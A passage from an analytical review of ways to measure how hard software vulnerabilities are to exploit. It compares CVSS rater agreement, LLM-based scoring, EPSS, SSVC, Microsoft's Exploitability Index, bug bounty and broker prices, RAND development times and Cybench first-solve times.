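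However, raters can agree on the band while disagreeing about the answers behind it. In Wunder's survey, the reference ratings for the Acrobat and Chrome flaws differ only in Attack Vector, and their scores, 7.8 and 8.8, are both "high". The payment study also covered threats to a single system, so its raters had less unfamiliar software to understand than someone rating a mixed list.

Language models can score thousands of descriptions, but they too need the relevant information. *From Description to Score* (2025) compared six models' ratings with reference CVSS values. On Attack Complexity, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, matched the reference value 84.7% of the time. Always choosing the most common value would have matched 83.9% of the time, and the other five models did worse than that. The models did much better relative to this baseline on other metrics. On loss of integrity, for example,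 GPT-5 reached 78%, compared with 37% for the baseline.

Newer models may do better, but the gap between metrics suggests that short descriptions often leave out information a rater needs to judge complexity. The evaluators in Wunder's preliminary survey had complained about the same problem.

Models can also differ from experts in a consistent direction. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), senior and specialist professionals gave higher average risk ratings than five models did across 18 questions. The questions covered general security risks rather than CVSS scores, but a panel of models could similarly agree with one another and still share the same error.

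### Clearer definitions and fuller descriptions

Better definitions may not be enough to make raters agree. FIRST had already documented how to score stored cross-site scripting, but about 42% of participants still didn't give the documented answer. The guidance was spread over several documents that few people opened. Wunder and colleagues suggest putting more of it into the online calculator, which 77% of participants used, but they did not test that.

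Giving raters fuller descriptions has had mixed results. In *Identifying Relevant Information Cues for Vulnerability Assessment Using CVSS* (2018), researchers added information to some of the descriptions that 67 students scored. For one flaw, the added text explained that the attacker had to be able to alter traffic between the victim and a web server the victim had visited. Students who read it made fewer mistakes about User Interaction, and there was weaker evidence that they made fewer about Attack Complexity. For another flaw, extra information led to more mistakes.

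More context also gives raters more to work out. *Estimating the Assessment Difficulty of CVSS Environmental Metrics* reports an experiment in which 29 master's students adjusted scores for particular networks. The students found the scoring rules significantly harder to apply when the network was divided into segments than when it was flat. Leaving out such conditions might improve agreement between raters, but a difficulty rating has to account for them.

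### Training and calibration

There is better evidence for training, provided that it concerns the task itself. Security students outperformed other students in Allodi's experiment, and knowledge of the rules predicted correct answers in Wunder's survey. Practice may also help. *Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (2026) tested a program that highlights keywords in vulnerability descriptions, with 389 participants recruited online. Participants improved significantly on later tasks through learning. The highlighting helped with some metrics, including Attack Complexity, but did not consistently make participants more accurate. It could also make them more confident, which is a drawback if their accuracy doesn't rise too.

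Raters can agree much more closely after calibration, in which they align their use of a scale. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), a study involving web attack code, reports kappas of 0.22 to 0.41 between pairs of experts before calibration and 0.93 to 0.97 afterwards.

Some of that gain may come from raters learning one another's habits, which a new rater can help check. When a fourth expert rechecked the scores, agreement was 0.85 on the main dataset and 0.59 on a second one. The calibrated raters had reached 0.72 and 0.74 on the second dataset's two batches. The rechecks used a different statistic, the intraclass correlation, so only the figures for the second dataset are directly comparable. Reports of high agreement after calibration should therefore include how closely an outsider using the same written rubric agrees with the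 raters.

### Averaging raters and ranking pairs

Combining raters' scores works when they make different mistakes. If five people each had a 65% chance of judging Attack Complexity correctly, and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote would be right about 76% of the time. But raters often make the same mistake, because a confusing description or an unfamiliar rule misleads many people at once. For example, a majority vote among Wunder's participants would have given the wrong Scope for both cross-site scripting flaws.

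*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) tested averaging and ranking together. Twelve members of the CVSS committee compared 66 common vectors (sets of CVSS ratings) two at a time, saying which was more severe or whether the two were equal. A program used their answers to put the vectors in order, so nobody had to compare every pair. Members took 3.5 hours on average to make their comparisons.

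On average, two members disagreed on 22.5% of pairs. They chose opposite directions on 14.4% of pairs, and in the remaining disagreements one of them considered the vectors equal. One member, whose results stood out, repeated the exercise and differed from their own first attempt on 27.9% of pairs. Ranking did not remove the inconsistency over time that Wunder had found in scores.

Comparing the raters' rankings made one kind of mistake easy to catch. One rater's ranking disagreed with everyone else's on 82% of pairs because that rater had entered every judgement backwards. Reversing the ranking reduced the disagreement to 26%.

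The researchers combined the 12 raters' rankings by a voting procedure and measured how far the CVSS 3.1 scores were from the nearest set of scores that fitted the combined ranking. The average distance shrank as they added raters and then levelled off, reaching 0.13 points with all 12. Replacing the inconsistent member's first attempt with the second changed the main results by at most 0.04. This is good evidence that pooling reduces the effect of individual slips, but it isn't independent evidence that the scores are correct, because the raters belonged to the committee that maintains the CVSS formula.

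Expertise doesn't guarantee closer agreement either. *The Generation of Security Scoring Systems Leveraging Human Expert Opinion* (2021) reports a forerunner of the experiment, in which three security researchers with no experience as vulnerability analysts compared 65 vectors. They gave opposite answers for about 9% of the relationships, fewer than the committee members did.

Raters in both ranking experiments had an easier task than those in Wunder's survey, because they received finished vectors and didn't have to decide whether a malicious PDF was a Network or a Local attack. Experts ranking real exploits by difficulty would first have to understand each exploit, and could disagree about that as well as about the order. None of these experiments had the same people both score and rank the same vulnerabilities, so they can't show that ranking produces more agreement than scoring.

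## Ratings compared with what attackers exploited

Records of real attacks can be used to check ratings without relying on other raters' opinions. If a rating reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit, attackers should exploit highly rated flaws more often than others. Researchers have checked CVSS this way for more than a decade, and Microsoft has published some results for its Exploitability Index.

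Most of these studies turn the rating into a yes-or-no rule, such as "fix everything that scores 7 or above", and measure the rule's precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, and recall is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that the rule flagged. Neither figure means much alone. For example, a rule that flags everything has perfect recall but very low precision.

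### CVSS scores and later attacks

*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) treated the CVSS score like a medical test, with a medium or high score as a positive result. When compared with records of attacks, the test missed 21% of exploited flaws, but only 3% of those in exploit kits, the ready-made attack packages that criminals sell. It also flagged many flaws that nobody attacked.

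Later studies mostly used a cut-off of 7, where the "high" severity band begins. *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (Roytman and Jacobs, 2019) put its precision at about 5–7% and its recall at about 45–65%. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* repeats the measurement with about 239,000 scored vulnerabilities and evidence that attackers exploit around 12,000 a month. The CVSS cut-off flagged 50.7% of the vulnerabilities, with a recall of 74.6% and a precision of about 6%. Empirical Security develops EPSS, so it has an interest in the comparison.

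Picking 50.7% of the vulnerabilities at random would catch, on average, 50.7% of the exploited ones. Selecting by CVSS score caught about 1.5 times as many, so the score carries some information about which vulnerabilities attackers will exploit, but not much.

Few organisations can deal with half of all published vulnerabilities. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested what happens if a team can examine only 5%. They reconstructed the scores that each vulnerability had 30 days after publication and listed the top 5% by CVSS and the top 5% by EPSS. They then counted how many on each list CISA added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities over the next 180 days.

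| Publication period | Vulnerabilities | Places on each list | Added to the catalogue | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 38,368 | 1,919 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 15,141 | 758 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

A random 5% would catch about two of the 40, and one or none of the 11.

The CVSS results depended heavily on chance because flaws tied at a score of 9.8 filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the 2025 list. Martinuz and Ceravolo chose among the tied flaws by order of publication. Other choices could have changed the number CVSS caught to anywhere from 3 to 9 in 2025 and from 1 to 5 in early 2026. EPSS therefore clearly did better in 2025, but either method could have come out ahead in 2026. Of the 40 flaws, 21 were on neither method's list.

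The test also leaves out the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited earliest. By day 30, the catalogue already contained 92 of the 2025 vulnerabilities, more than twice as many as were added later.

CVSS's exploitability metrics, which rate ease of attack, could still be useful even though the whole score has a poor record. Mussa tested them separately in a dissertation by checking whether exploits existed for 813 vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer and Windows 7. Neither these metrics nor Microsoft's ratings correlated strongly with the existence of an exploit, and both produced many false alarms. This result is more relevant than the whole score's record to anyone who wants to judge difficulty from a CVSS vector.

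### Criticisms of CVSS

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found too little justification for the CVSS formula. Version 3.1 assigns numeric weights to answers that are only ordered categories. High complexity is harder than Low, but that order doesn't imply weights of 0.44 and 0.77.

The choice of weights can decide which of two flaws ranks higher. Suppose one flaw can be attacked over the network but has High complexity, another needs local access but has Low complexity, and they are otherwise alike. The weights multiply to 0.85 × 0.44 = 0.37 for the network flaw and 0.55 × 0.77 = 0.42 for the local one, so the local flaw is rated more exploitable. If FIRST had set the weight for High at 0.55, still well below Low, the network flaw would have come out at 0.47 and ranked higher. Version 4.0 replaced the formula with expert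 rankings, but Koscinski and colleagues describe version 3 as the most widely used.

A second complaint is that organisations treat severity as if it were risk. According to *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (2018), the security standard for companies that handle payment cards set a hard threshold for patching at a CVSS score of 4. Empirical Security's *EPSS* notes that many practitioners expect the score to track exploitation, which CVSS doesn't measure.

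One flaw can also have several published scores, because NVD distributes other organisations' ratings alongside its own. A week after its publication in December 2025, CVE-2025-68613 had a score of 9.9 from another organisation. By day 30 NVD had rated it 8.8, which took it off the CVSS list because Martinuz and Ceravolo's rules gave NVD's rating priority. But CISA added the flaw to the catalogue in March 2026. When Martinuz and Ceravolo used only NVD's own scores, the CVSS catch fell from 5 to 1 for 2025 and from 4 to 0 for early 2026.

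### How often Microsoft was right

When Microsoft launched its Exploitability Index in 2008, it already knew that most of the vulnerabilities it fixed never got a public exploit. Microsoft's *Predicting the Future* estimates that roughly 30% did each year. Some of the rest were hard to exploit, but others didn't interest attackers or were in products that few people used.

*One Month Analysis* (Reavey, 2008) reviewed the forecasts after their first month. Four flaws with the top rating had working public exploits within two weeks, while at least five others with that rating had none. None of the four flaws with the lowest rating had a working public exploit. Reavey, who directed Microsoft's security response centre, cared most about not rating a flaw too low, because customers might then delay an urgent update.

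Microsoft later released figures for the first half of 2009, which ITBusiness.ca reported:

| Rating | Vulnerabilities | Publicly exploited within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (consistent exploit code likely) | 41 | 11 |
| 2 or 3 (unreliable or unlikely) | 46 | 0 |

The top rating had a precision of 27% and a recall of 100%, as it went to 41 of the 87 flaws, including all 11 that attackers exploited. Andrew Storms, of the security company nCircle, called this "not as good as a coin toss", but a random choice of 41 flaws would have contained only about five of the 11. If exploitation had nothing to do with the rating, the chance of all 11 landing in the top category would be about 1 in 9,000, though the true chance is probably higher because some of the flaws shared a bulletin and may not be independent. The index did separate flaws that attackers used from many that they didn't. Storms's better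 criticism was that a top category containing nearly half the flaws doesn't help customers much in deciding what to patch first.

Microsoft replied that attackers could have exploited the other 30 flaws reliably too, but that nobody had published the exploit code. If so, those ratings correctly judged how feasible the exploits were, even though they were wrong as forecasts. Outsiders couldn't check because Microsoft kept its method closed, as *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) points out.

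The same paper records that Microsoft began rating current and older versions of its software separately in 2011, after the complaints about ignored mitigations. Microsoft's current index again gives each flaw one rating, for the version at greatest risk.

### A catalogue, a forecast and a decision tree

Practitioners have built several alternatives to sorting flaws by severity. The most direct is a list of flaws that attackers have already exploited. CISA set up such a list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, in 2021. An accompanying directive required federal agencies to patch the listed flaws within fixed periods (SecurityWeek, *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*). The catalogue gives the date CISA listed each flaw, which may be long after the first attack.

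EPSS estimates the probability that a vulnerability will be exploited in the next 30 days. It updates the estimate daily, using data that include the vulnerability's age, vendor, description and CVSS ratings, online mentions of it, and any published exploit code. The first version used only 16 variables, few enough to calculate in a spreadsheet. Cyentia's *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* reports a test on 25,159 vulnerabilities published between June 2016 and June 2018, in which the model matched the recall of the CVSS cut-off of 7 with 1,091 fixes instead of 2,773.

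Later versions use machine learning and more than a thousand variables. At roughly the same recall, version 4 flagged 6% of vulnerabilities with 47% precision, while the CVSS cut-off flagged 50.7% with about 6% precision.

Version 5 of EPSS went live on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 vulnerabilities. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* compares versions 4 and 5 on how well they rank exploited flaws above the others. On the same data, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1.

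Koscinski and colleagues are less enthusiastic about EPSS. They found that it had given fewer than 20% of known exploited flaws a probability above 50% at any time before CISA listed them. They count this as a failure to predict exploitation, which seems too harsh. If a forecaster gives each of 100 flaws a 10% chance of being exploited and attackers exploit ten of them, the forecasts were accurate. Knowing that a flaw has a 10% chance is also useful when most flaws have a far smaller one.

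An EPSS score depends on more than the flaw itself. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* shows one vulnerability's estimated probability of exploitation rising from 0.04% to 0.71% on the day EPSS version 5 replaced version 4, presumably because the model had changed. *FORGE* (2026) objects that EPSS relies heavily on whether exploit code exists, though nobody runs the code to see whether it works.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) does without a score. Its users work through a decision tree, in which each answer leads to another question and finally to a recommended action. CISA's tree asks about:

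- the state of exploitation
- whether an attacker could automate the attack
- how much control a successful attack gives
- how far it would affect the organisation's mission and public well-being.

The result is one of four labels. "Track" means that no action is needed yet, and "Track*" means that the flaw needs closer watching. "Attend" means that it needs supervisors' attention and a fix sooner than usual, and "Act" means that it needs leaders' attention and a fix as soon as possible. Software makers and the organisations that run their software face different decisions, and *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes how SSVC gives each group different factors to consider.

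The question about automation comes closest to measuring difficulty, but it concerns repeating an attack, not writing the exploit. The raters in Koscinski's study answered "no" if, for example, a victim had to click on a malicious link. An exploit that ran unaided could get a "yes" even if it took a year to write.

Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a score from a neural network on 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Cohen's kappa between different systems ranged from −0.01 to 0.03, no better than chance. But low agreement between CVSS and EPSS was almost inevitable because the researchers divided each scale into ten equal bands, and EPSS scores are mostly in the lowest bands while CVSS scores tend to be high. Two systems could rank the vulnerabilities in the same order and still have a kappa near zero. Rank correlation, which compares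 only the order, showed a weak to moderate relationship between CVSS and EPSS.

### Predicting whether an exploit will appear

EPSS forecasts attacks. Other researchers have tried to forecast whether somebody will develop a working exploit, even if nobody then uses it in an attack. This is closer to measuring difficulty, because it doesn't depend on an attacker's decision to attack.

*Expected Exploitability* (2021) introduced a score that estimates how likely a functional exploit is to be developed and is updated as new information comes out. CVSS ratings describe a flaw at the time of disclosure, when little may be public. In the following days, people post technical write-ups and proofs of concept, which a model can use to predict which flaws will get a working exploit. On a set of 103,137 vulnerabilities, this approach reached 86% precision one month after disclosure, compared with 49%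 for existing metrics. Its performance was near its peak within ten days of disclosure.

The model's training examples of unexploitable vulnerabilities are in practice those with no known exploit. Someone may have written an exploit and kept it private, or nobody may have tried. The paper tries to correct for this flaw. The score also depends on other people's progress. If a proof of concept is already online, a high score may partly reflect how little work remains.

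### Faster deadlines in 2026

CISA rewrote its rules for federal agencies in June 2026 and warned that AI may further narrow the time between the release of a patch and its exploitation (CISA, 2026). The new directive, BOD 26-04, sets priorities by four factors, which do not include a CVSS score: whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much control the exploit gives.

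*US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that, in the most serious cases, agencies have three calendar days to fix the affected software, disable it or take it off the internet. The rules also affect private companies, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, made matching rules mandatory by 7 December. Deadlines this short are already in use. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on Tuesday 27 October, reports an order to address flaws in the programming language PHP within two days, even though it was unclear how many attacks had succeeded.

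Empirical Security (2026) trained the new version of EPSS, version 5, partly with Anthropic's Mythos model in mind, expecting many newly discovered vulnerabilities. Anthropic had recommended using EPSS to decide which of them to deal with first.

### Attackers choose what pays

Attack records reflect attackers' interests as well as the difficulty of exploits. In Cyentia's data, attackers exploited 21.2% of Microsoft's vulnerabilities and 15.9% of Adobe's, but only 0.8% of Apple's and Google's. Microsoft's flaws were unlikely to be more than 25 times as easy to exploit as Apple's and Google's. Microsoft's software ran on many office computers, so an exploit for it had more potential victims, and defenders were probably more likely to notice the attacks.

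Attackers also appear to weigh effort against reward. *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* found a clear trade-off between the two in attack data from the security company Symantec. A flaw that is easy to exploit but gains the attacker little may attract fewer attacks than a harder one that gives full control. Once one exploit gets an attacker into a system, they also have no reason to write another, even if it would be simple.

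A flaw listed in the KEV catalogue may have been hard to exploit, even if attackers have used it many times. Thousands of attacks may use copies of code that one well-funded team took months to write.

An accurate rating can look like a false alarm if people act on it. Reavey suggested that customers may have patched Microsoft's top-rated flaws faster because Microsoft drew attention to them, making those flaws less attractive to attackers.

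The records are better evidence that a flaw was easy to exploit than that it was hard. If a working exploit appears two days after a patch, and its author didn't already know about the flaw, then writing it took at most two days with the patch to work from. But a flaw could still be trivial to exploit even if no exploit appears in two years.

AI agents could also change which flaws attackers target by reducing the work needed to produce an exploit. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, well before the public patch. Most of the attack data in these studies date from when an exploit took a skilled person's time. As exploits take less of that time, attackers can go after flaws they used to ignore, and the estimated likelihood of exploitation may rise for flaws that are as hard as ever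 for a person to exploit.

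## What exploit prices and bug bounties reveal

Exploit writers decide whether the price a buyer offers is worth their time. Most public prices come from bug bounties, programmes in which a software maker pays outsiders to report flaws. Others come from brokers, who buy exploits and resell them, largely to governments.

A price is more useful for setting a limit on an exploit's difficulty than for measuring it. Someone who collects a $10,000 reward probably expected the work to cost them less than that, unless they mainly wanted the practice or the credit. If nobody collects it, the exploit may be too hard for the money, another buyer may pay more, or nobody may have tried.

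### Paying for demonstrated effect

Bounty programmes usually set their tiers by what a researcher can show a flaw doing. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as they stood in March 2025, offered these maximum rewards for memory corruption in Chrome:

| Where the flaw is | Basic evidence of a memory error | High-quality report of corruption | Controlled write to memory | Running code |
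|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the sandbox | $25,000 | $35,000 | $90,000 | $250,000 |
| In a highly privileged process, such as the graphics process | $10,000 | $15,000 | $70,000 | $85,000 |
| Inside the sandbox | $7,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 |

Going from a controlled write to running code added $5,000 to the reward inside the sandbox and $160,000 outside it. That step is unlikely to be 32 times as hard outside, but the code can do far more damage there. Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* says reward amounts depend on potential harm and the quality of the report.

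Some obstacles even lowered the reward. A memory error outside the sandbox earned only $5,000 to $10,000 if the attacker had to win a race condition or get the user to do one or two ordinary things. If the attack needed a long series of user actions, the reward fell to between $1,000 and $2,000. Such flaws are harder to exploit than the ones in the table, but they put fewer users at risk.

Google pays more when a researcher defeats a defence it wants tested. MiraclePtr is a Chrome mitigation for use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. In 2024, SecurityWeek reported that Google had raised the reward for bypassing it from $100,115 to $250,128. A price for bypassing one named mitigation comes closer to measuring that mitigation's strength, although the increase doesn't show that MiraclePtr had become two and a half times as strong.

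### Captured flags as proof

Several schemes use the same form of proof as capture-the-flag competitions. In v8CTF, which Google (2023) launched partly to see how new mitigations perform against real exploits, a contestant attacks a copy of V8 on Google's servers and retrieves a secret string. According to Lee and Brumley, whose benchmark uses eligible bugs, v8CTF pays $10,000 for the first exploit of a bug, including an N-day, that works against the deployed version. Under the terms in Help Net Security's *Exploit writers invited to probe Chrome’s V8 engine, Google Cloud’s KVM*, the exploit had to finish in under five minutes and succeed at least 80% of the time. A contestant who discovered the bug can also collect the ordinary Chrome bounty.

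The v8CTF reward is therefore unlike most prices in that it pays for exploitation separately from discovery. But because the reward is a flat $10,000, it can't be used to rank the bugs by difficulty of exploitation. It shows only that somebody thought each claimed exploit was worth writing for that amount.

Google's scheme for the Linux kernel, kernelCTF, breaks the price into parts. Google (2023) introduced it with a maximum of $133,337 per submission. An early version of Google's kernelCTF rules, from when the main target ran Linux 6.1, listed these amounts for that target:

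| Part of the reward | Amount | What the contestant had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Base | $21,337 | A captured flag |
| Stability bonus | $10,000 | The exploit works in at least 90% of runs |
| Reduced attack surface bonus | $20,000 | The exploit works without unprivileged user namespaces, a kernel feature that many exploits rely on |
| Zero-day bonus | $20,000 | The flaw was unpatched and undisclosed at submission |

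An exploit that qualified for every bonus earned $71,337. The stability and attack-surface bonuses are about as close as a published price comes to paying for difficulty, because each pays for a specific extra requirement. The zero-day bonus also depends on timing, since an exploit could earn $20,000 less than an identical one submitted before the flaw was disclosed. Only the first submission for each version of the main target earned anything, so a later exploit could be just as hard to write and earn nothing.

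Google has also changed its kernel rewards for policy reasons. Google (2021) tripled its earlier rewards, to between $31,337 and $50,337, to encourage more kernel research. Three months later, Google (2022) raised the reward for some N-day exploits from $31,337 to $71,337. Nothing in the announcement suggests that those exploits had become more than twice as hard to write.

Pwn2Own, a contest run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, requires a live demonstration. Teams get a few timed attempts against a fully patched product, in an order set by a random draw. A team may win less if an earlier one has already used the same flaw, so its prize depends partly on the draw. A successful attempt is good evidence that an exploit works under time pressure, but the time limit doesn't cover preparation, which may have taken months.

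### Apple's flags and prices

Apple has built flags into its operating systems. At startup, the system chooses random numbers and stores them where any program can read them. Apple explains that researchers use these numbers to prove one of three levels of control: putting a chosen value in a processor register, reading or writing at a chosen memory address, or making the program jump to a chosen address. The crash log records which level the researcher reached.

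These Target Flags leave little room for disagreement about what an exploit achieved, but they don't measure how hard it was to achieve. An exploit gets the same flag whether the flaw it uses gives control of memory almost immediately or only after months of work.

Apple currently offers these maximum rewards:

| Where the attack starts | What it reaches | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Over the network, with no user action | Kernel | $2,000,000 |
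| Over the network, with no user action | Ordinary programs | $350,000 |
| Over the network, with user action | Kernel | $1,000,000 |
| A radio signal from nearby | Main processor | $1,000,000 |
| A malicious page in Safari | Kernel | $1,000,000 |
| A malicious page in Safari | Outside the browser's sandbox | $300,000 |
| A malicious page in Safari | Inside the sandbox | $10,000 |
| A malicious app on an iPhone | Kernel | $500,000 |
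| A malicious app on an iPhone | Sensitive user data | $100,000 |
| Physical access to a locked device | Sensitive user data | $500,000 |

Google and Apple offer similar maximum rewards for a complete browser attack, but they divide the money very differently. Google's $250,000 reward assumed that the attacker already controlled a sandboxed process, and Google would add up to $55,000 for gaining that control. A complete attack was therefore worth up to $305,000 to Google in March 2025. Apple now pays up to $300,000 for a similar attack on Safari, but $10,000 for running code inside the sandbox. Safari and Chrome are different programs, so some of the gap in sandbox rewards may reflect real differences in difficulty. Apple explains its lower reward by its priorities. It says browser engines are so complex that it relies mainly on isolating them, and it pays less for exploits that don't break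 the isolation.

Apple set most of these maximums in the autumn of 2025. The reward for taking over a device with no user action rose from $1 million to $2 million, and the reward for an attack needing one click rose from $250,000 to $1 million. Apple says its recent defences, including a memory protection introduced with the iPhone 17, have made exploits much harder and slower to develop. These defences are probably one reason the rewards rose.

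Difficulty can't be the only influence on these prices. Apple's reward for a zero-click attack used to be four times its reward for a one-click attack, and is now twice as large. The new defences may have made one-click attacks disproportionately harder, but Apple also says it was raising rewards for remote attacks and lowering them for routes that real attackers seldom use. The reward for an exploit that uses one of those routes could fall without the exploit getting easier.

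Apple's bounties show how much an exploit's price depends on its target. Apple pays up to $100,000 for a malicious app that escapes its sandbox on an iPhone and reaches sensitive data, but $5,000 for a sandbox escape demonstrated only on a Mac. The tasks don't match exactly, and iPhones may well be harder to attack, but a twentyfold price gap isn't evidence of a twentyfold gap in difficulty. Apple ties its top rewards to mercenary spyware, whose makers target the phones of particular people, and a Mac exploit could be just as hard to write and still be worth far less.

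### What brokers pay for

Brokers have published prices too, and these have generally risen as phones became harder to attack. In 2019, the broker Crowdfense advertised up to $3 million for phone exploits. By 2024, it offered $5–7 million for an exploit chain that took over an iPhone without any user action, and up to $5 million for an Android equivalent.

Supply can move prices in the other direction. In September 2019 another broker, Zerodium, offered up to $2.5 million for a no-click Android exploit chain and $2 million for an iPhone one. In May 2020 it announced that it would stop buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for two to three months because it had received too many, although these exploits took no less work to write than they had in April.

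These are advertised prices, and actual payments can be much lower. Apple offers bounties in the millions of dollars for the best exploits, but from 2020 to October 2025 it paid a little over $35 million to more than 800 people, an average of roughly $44,000 each.

A broker's price also includes things a bounty mostly doesn't:

- Exclusivity. The Chrome FAQ concedes that brokers may pay more than Google does, but says the money comes with conditions, including "buying your silence". Google won't reward a flaw that the finder has already sold this way.
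- Expected life. The exploit loses most of its value when the software maker fixes the flaw. Google is testing two Chrome security updates a week, which could shorten the useful life of an exploit without making it harder to write.
- Reliability. A failed attack can alert the target, so a buyer will pay extra for an exploit that works every time. This does track difficulty, since making an exploit reliable can take a lot of extra work.
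- Legal and moral risk. The seller doesn't control who uses the exploit or against whom, and may want more money for that reason.

Scarce skill also raises the price, and anyone building a difficulty scale would want to isolate its effect. No published price list separates it from the other factors. One could compare prices for exploits that differ only in a single mitigation, as kernelCTF's bonuses partly allow, but buyers rarely publish prices for such closely matched pairs.

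### What AI submissions did to prices

Bounty programmes received far more reports in 2026 because AI tools made flaws easier to find. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) says that by March the Chrome team had received more bug reports than in all of 2025. Google then changed its rules to pay a base reward of $500 for a memory-safety flaw, with multipliers for how easily an attacker could reach and exploit it. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, some rewards fell by 90%, and Google phased out the bonuses it had introduced a year earlier for controlling memory and running code.

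Google still pays up to $250,000 for a full chain, an attack that goes from a web page to code running outside the sandbox. It raised its top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million. That reward is for compromising the security chip in a Pixel phone with no user action and keeping control after a restart. The revised Android programme favours flaws that AI tools have more trouble finding.

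In October Google partly reversed the Chrome cuts. It raised the base reward to $2,000, with $4,000 for certain controlled reads and crashes and up to $20,000 for high-impact flaws (Gangwar, 2026, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*).

The original cut is some evidence about difficulty, because if agents can find memory errors by the hundred, finding one takes less human skill than before. But Google also wanted reports that added to what its own AI tools were finding. It fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. An outsider's report is worth less to a company that would soon have found the bug itself, however hard it was for the outsider to find. Memory errors also did not become four times as hard to find between spring and October.

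Other programmes limited what they would accept. Google stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source programme after a surge in automated submissions, many of them invalid. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes the pause as temporary. GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). Checking a report takes time whether or not the flaw is real, so rewards now partly reflect the time spent reviewing bad submissions.

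Apple responded by relying more on proof. Its bounty guidelines make AI-discovered flaws ineligible without proper validation, and Apple may stop processing reports for 180 days from someone who keeps submitting unvalidated findings. It makes an exception for a report that clearly demonstrates the problem, such as by capturing a Target Flag. Unlike a price, a captured flag is equally good evidence whether a person or an agent wrote the exploit.

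An exploit's price can differ widely from the effort needed to produce it. The clearest example is the first $250,000 full-chain reward under Google's 2026 Chrome rules, which went to XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, for a chain of three zero-days. Dolan-Gavitt (2026), in *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, says that before language models such a chain took a team of four about six to nine months, and that XBOW built this one in six days. According to a company press release in Chinese, 中央社's *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), one researcher worked with AI agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at a computing cost of about $40,000.

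On those figures, the human labour fell from at least 24 person-months to less than a week. XBOW has a commercial interest in a dramatic comparison, and the six days exclude the work of building its platform, but the drop is very large even if the older estimate is several times too high. Yet Chrome's top reward for running code outside the sandbox was the same $250,000 in March 2025. Bounty prices change only when a company rewrites its rules, so they can stay the same long after the work has become much easier for anyone with the right tools.

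## How long the work takes people

The time people spend developing an exploit reflects its difficulty more closely than its price does. Time also has a natural unit, unlike the points in a rubric. A task that takes an expert ten hours uses ten times as much skilled labour as one that takes an hour, regardless of how many points a rubric gives for bypassing a mitigation. Exploit developers rarely publish how long their work took, so researchers have had to use calendar dates, competition times and experts' estimates.

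### RAND's record of exploit development

The best historical record comes from a private group of exploit developers, which gave some of its data to RAND, an American research organisation. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) reports the number of days between finding each flaw and completing a fully working exploit, for 159 of the group's zero-day exploits. The median was 22 days. Almost a third took a week or less, 71% took no more than 31 days, and 10% took more than 90. The fastest took one day and the slowest 955.

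These times are in calendar days, not working days. A developer who had not managed to exploit a flaw after a month of effort might set it aside until a customer asked for that kind of exploit. An exploit could also take a long time because it had to work on many versions of a program. Reliability problems delayed two exploits that took two years or more. One of them kept working in the laboratory but failing on real targets.

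The count starts once somebody has found the flaw, so it excludes the search, which people in the trade told Ablon and Bogart generally takes longer than writing the exploit. It also excludes the hardest cases, which are the flaws the group tried and failed to exploit.

Ablon and Bogart found no link between development time and the type of flaw, the platform, the availability of source code or the kind of exploit. With only 159 exploits, they could have missed a modest effect, but the result gives little support for predicting effort from such categories. The developer's background may matter more. Ablon and Bogart point out that an iPhone specialist already has building blocks to reuse and may finish much sooner than a newcomer.

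### First-solve times

Competitions give a cleaner measurement, because many teams get the same task and the organisers know when it was released. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) grades 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions by how long the first team took to solve each one. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The researchers preferred them to the points assigned by task writers, which NYU CTF Bench uses. They judged one of that benchmark's top-rated tasks comparable to a Cybench task that a team had solved in 45 minutes.

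First-solve time was a good predictor of which tasks 2024 models could solve. Eight models each had one attempt per task, with at most 15 rounds of commands. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 of the 40 tasks. Between them, the models solved 73% of the tasks with first-solve times of up to 11 minutes and none of those that took longer. The 15-round limit probably made this boundary sharper, since a task that takes people hours may need more commands than that.

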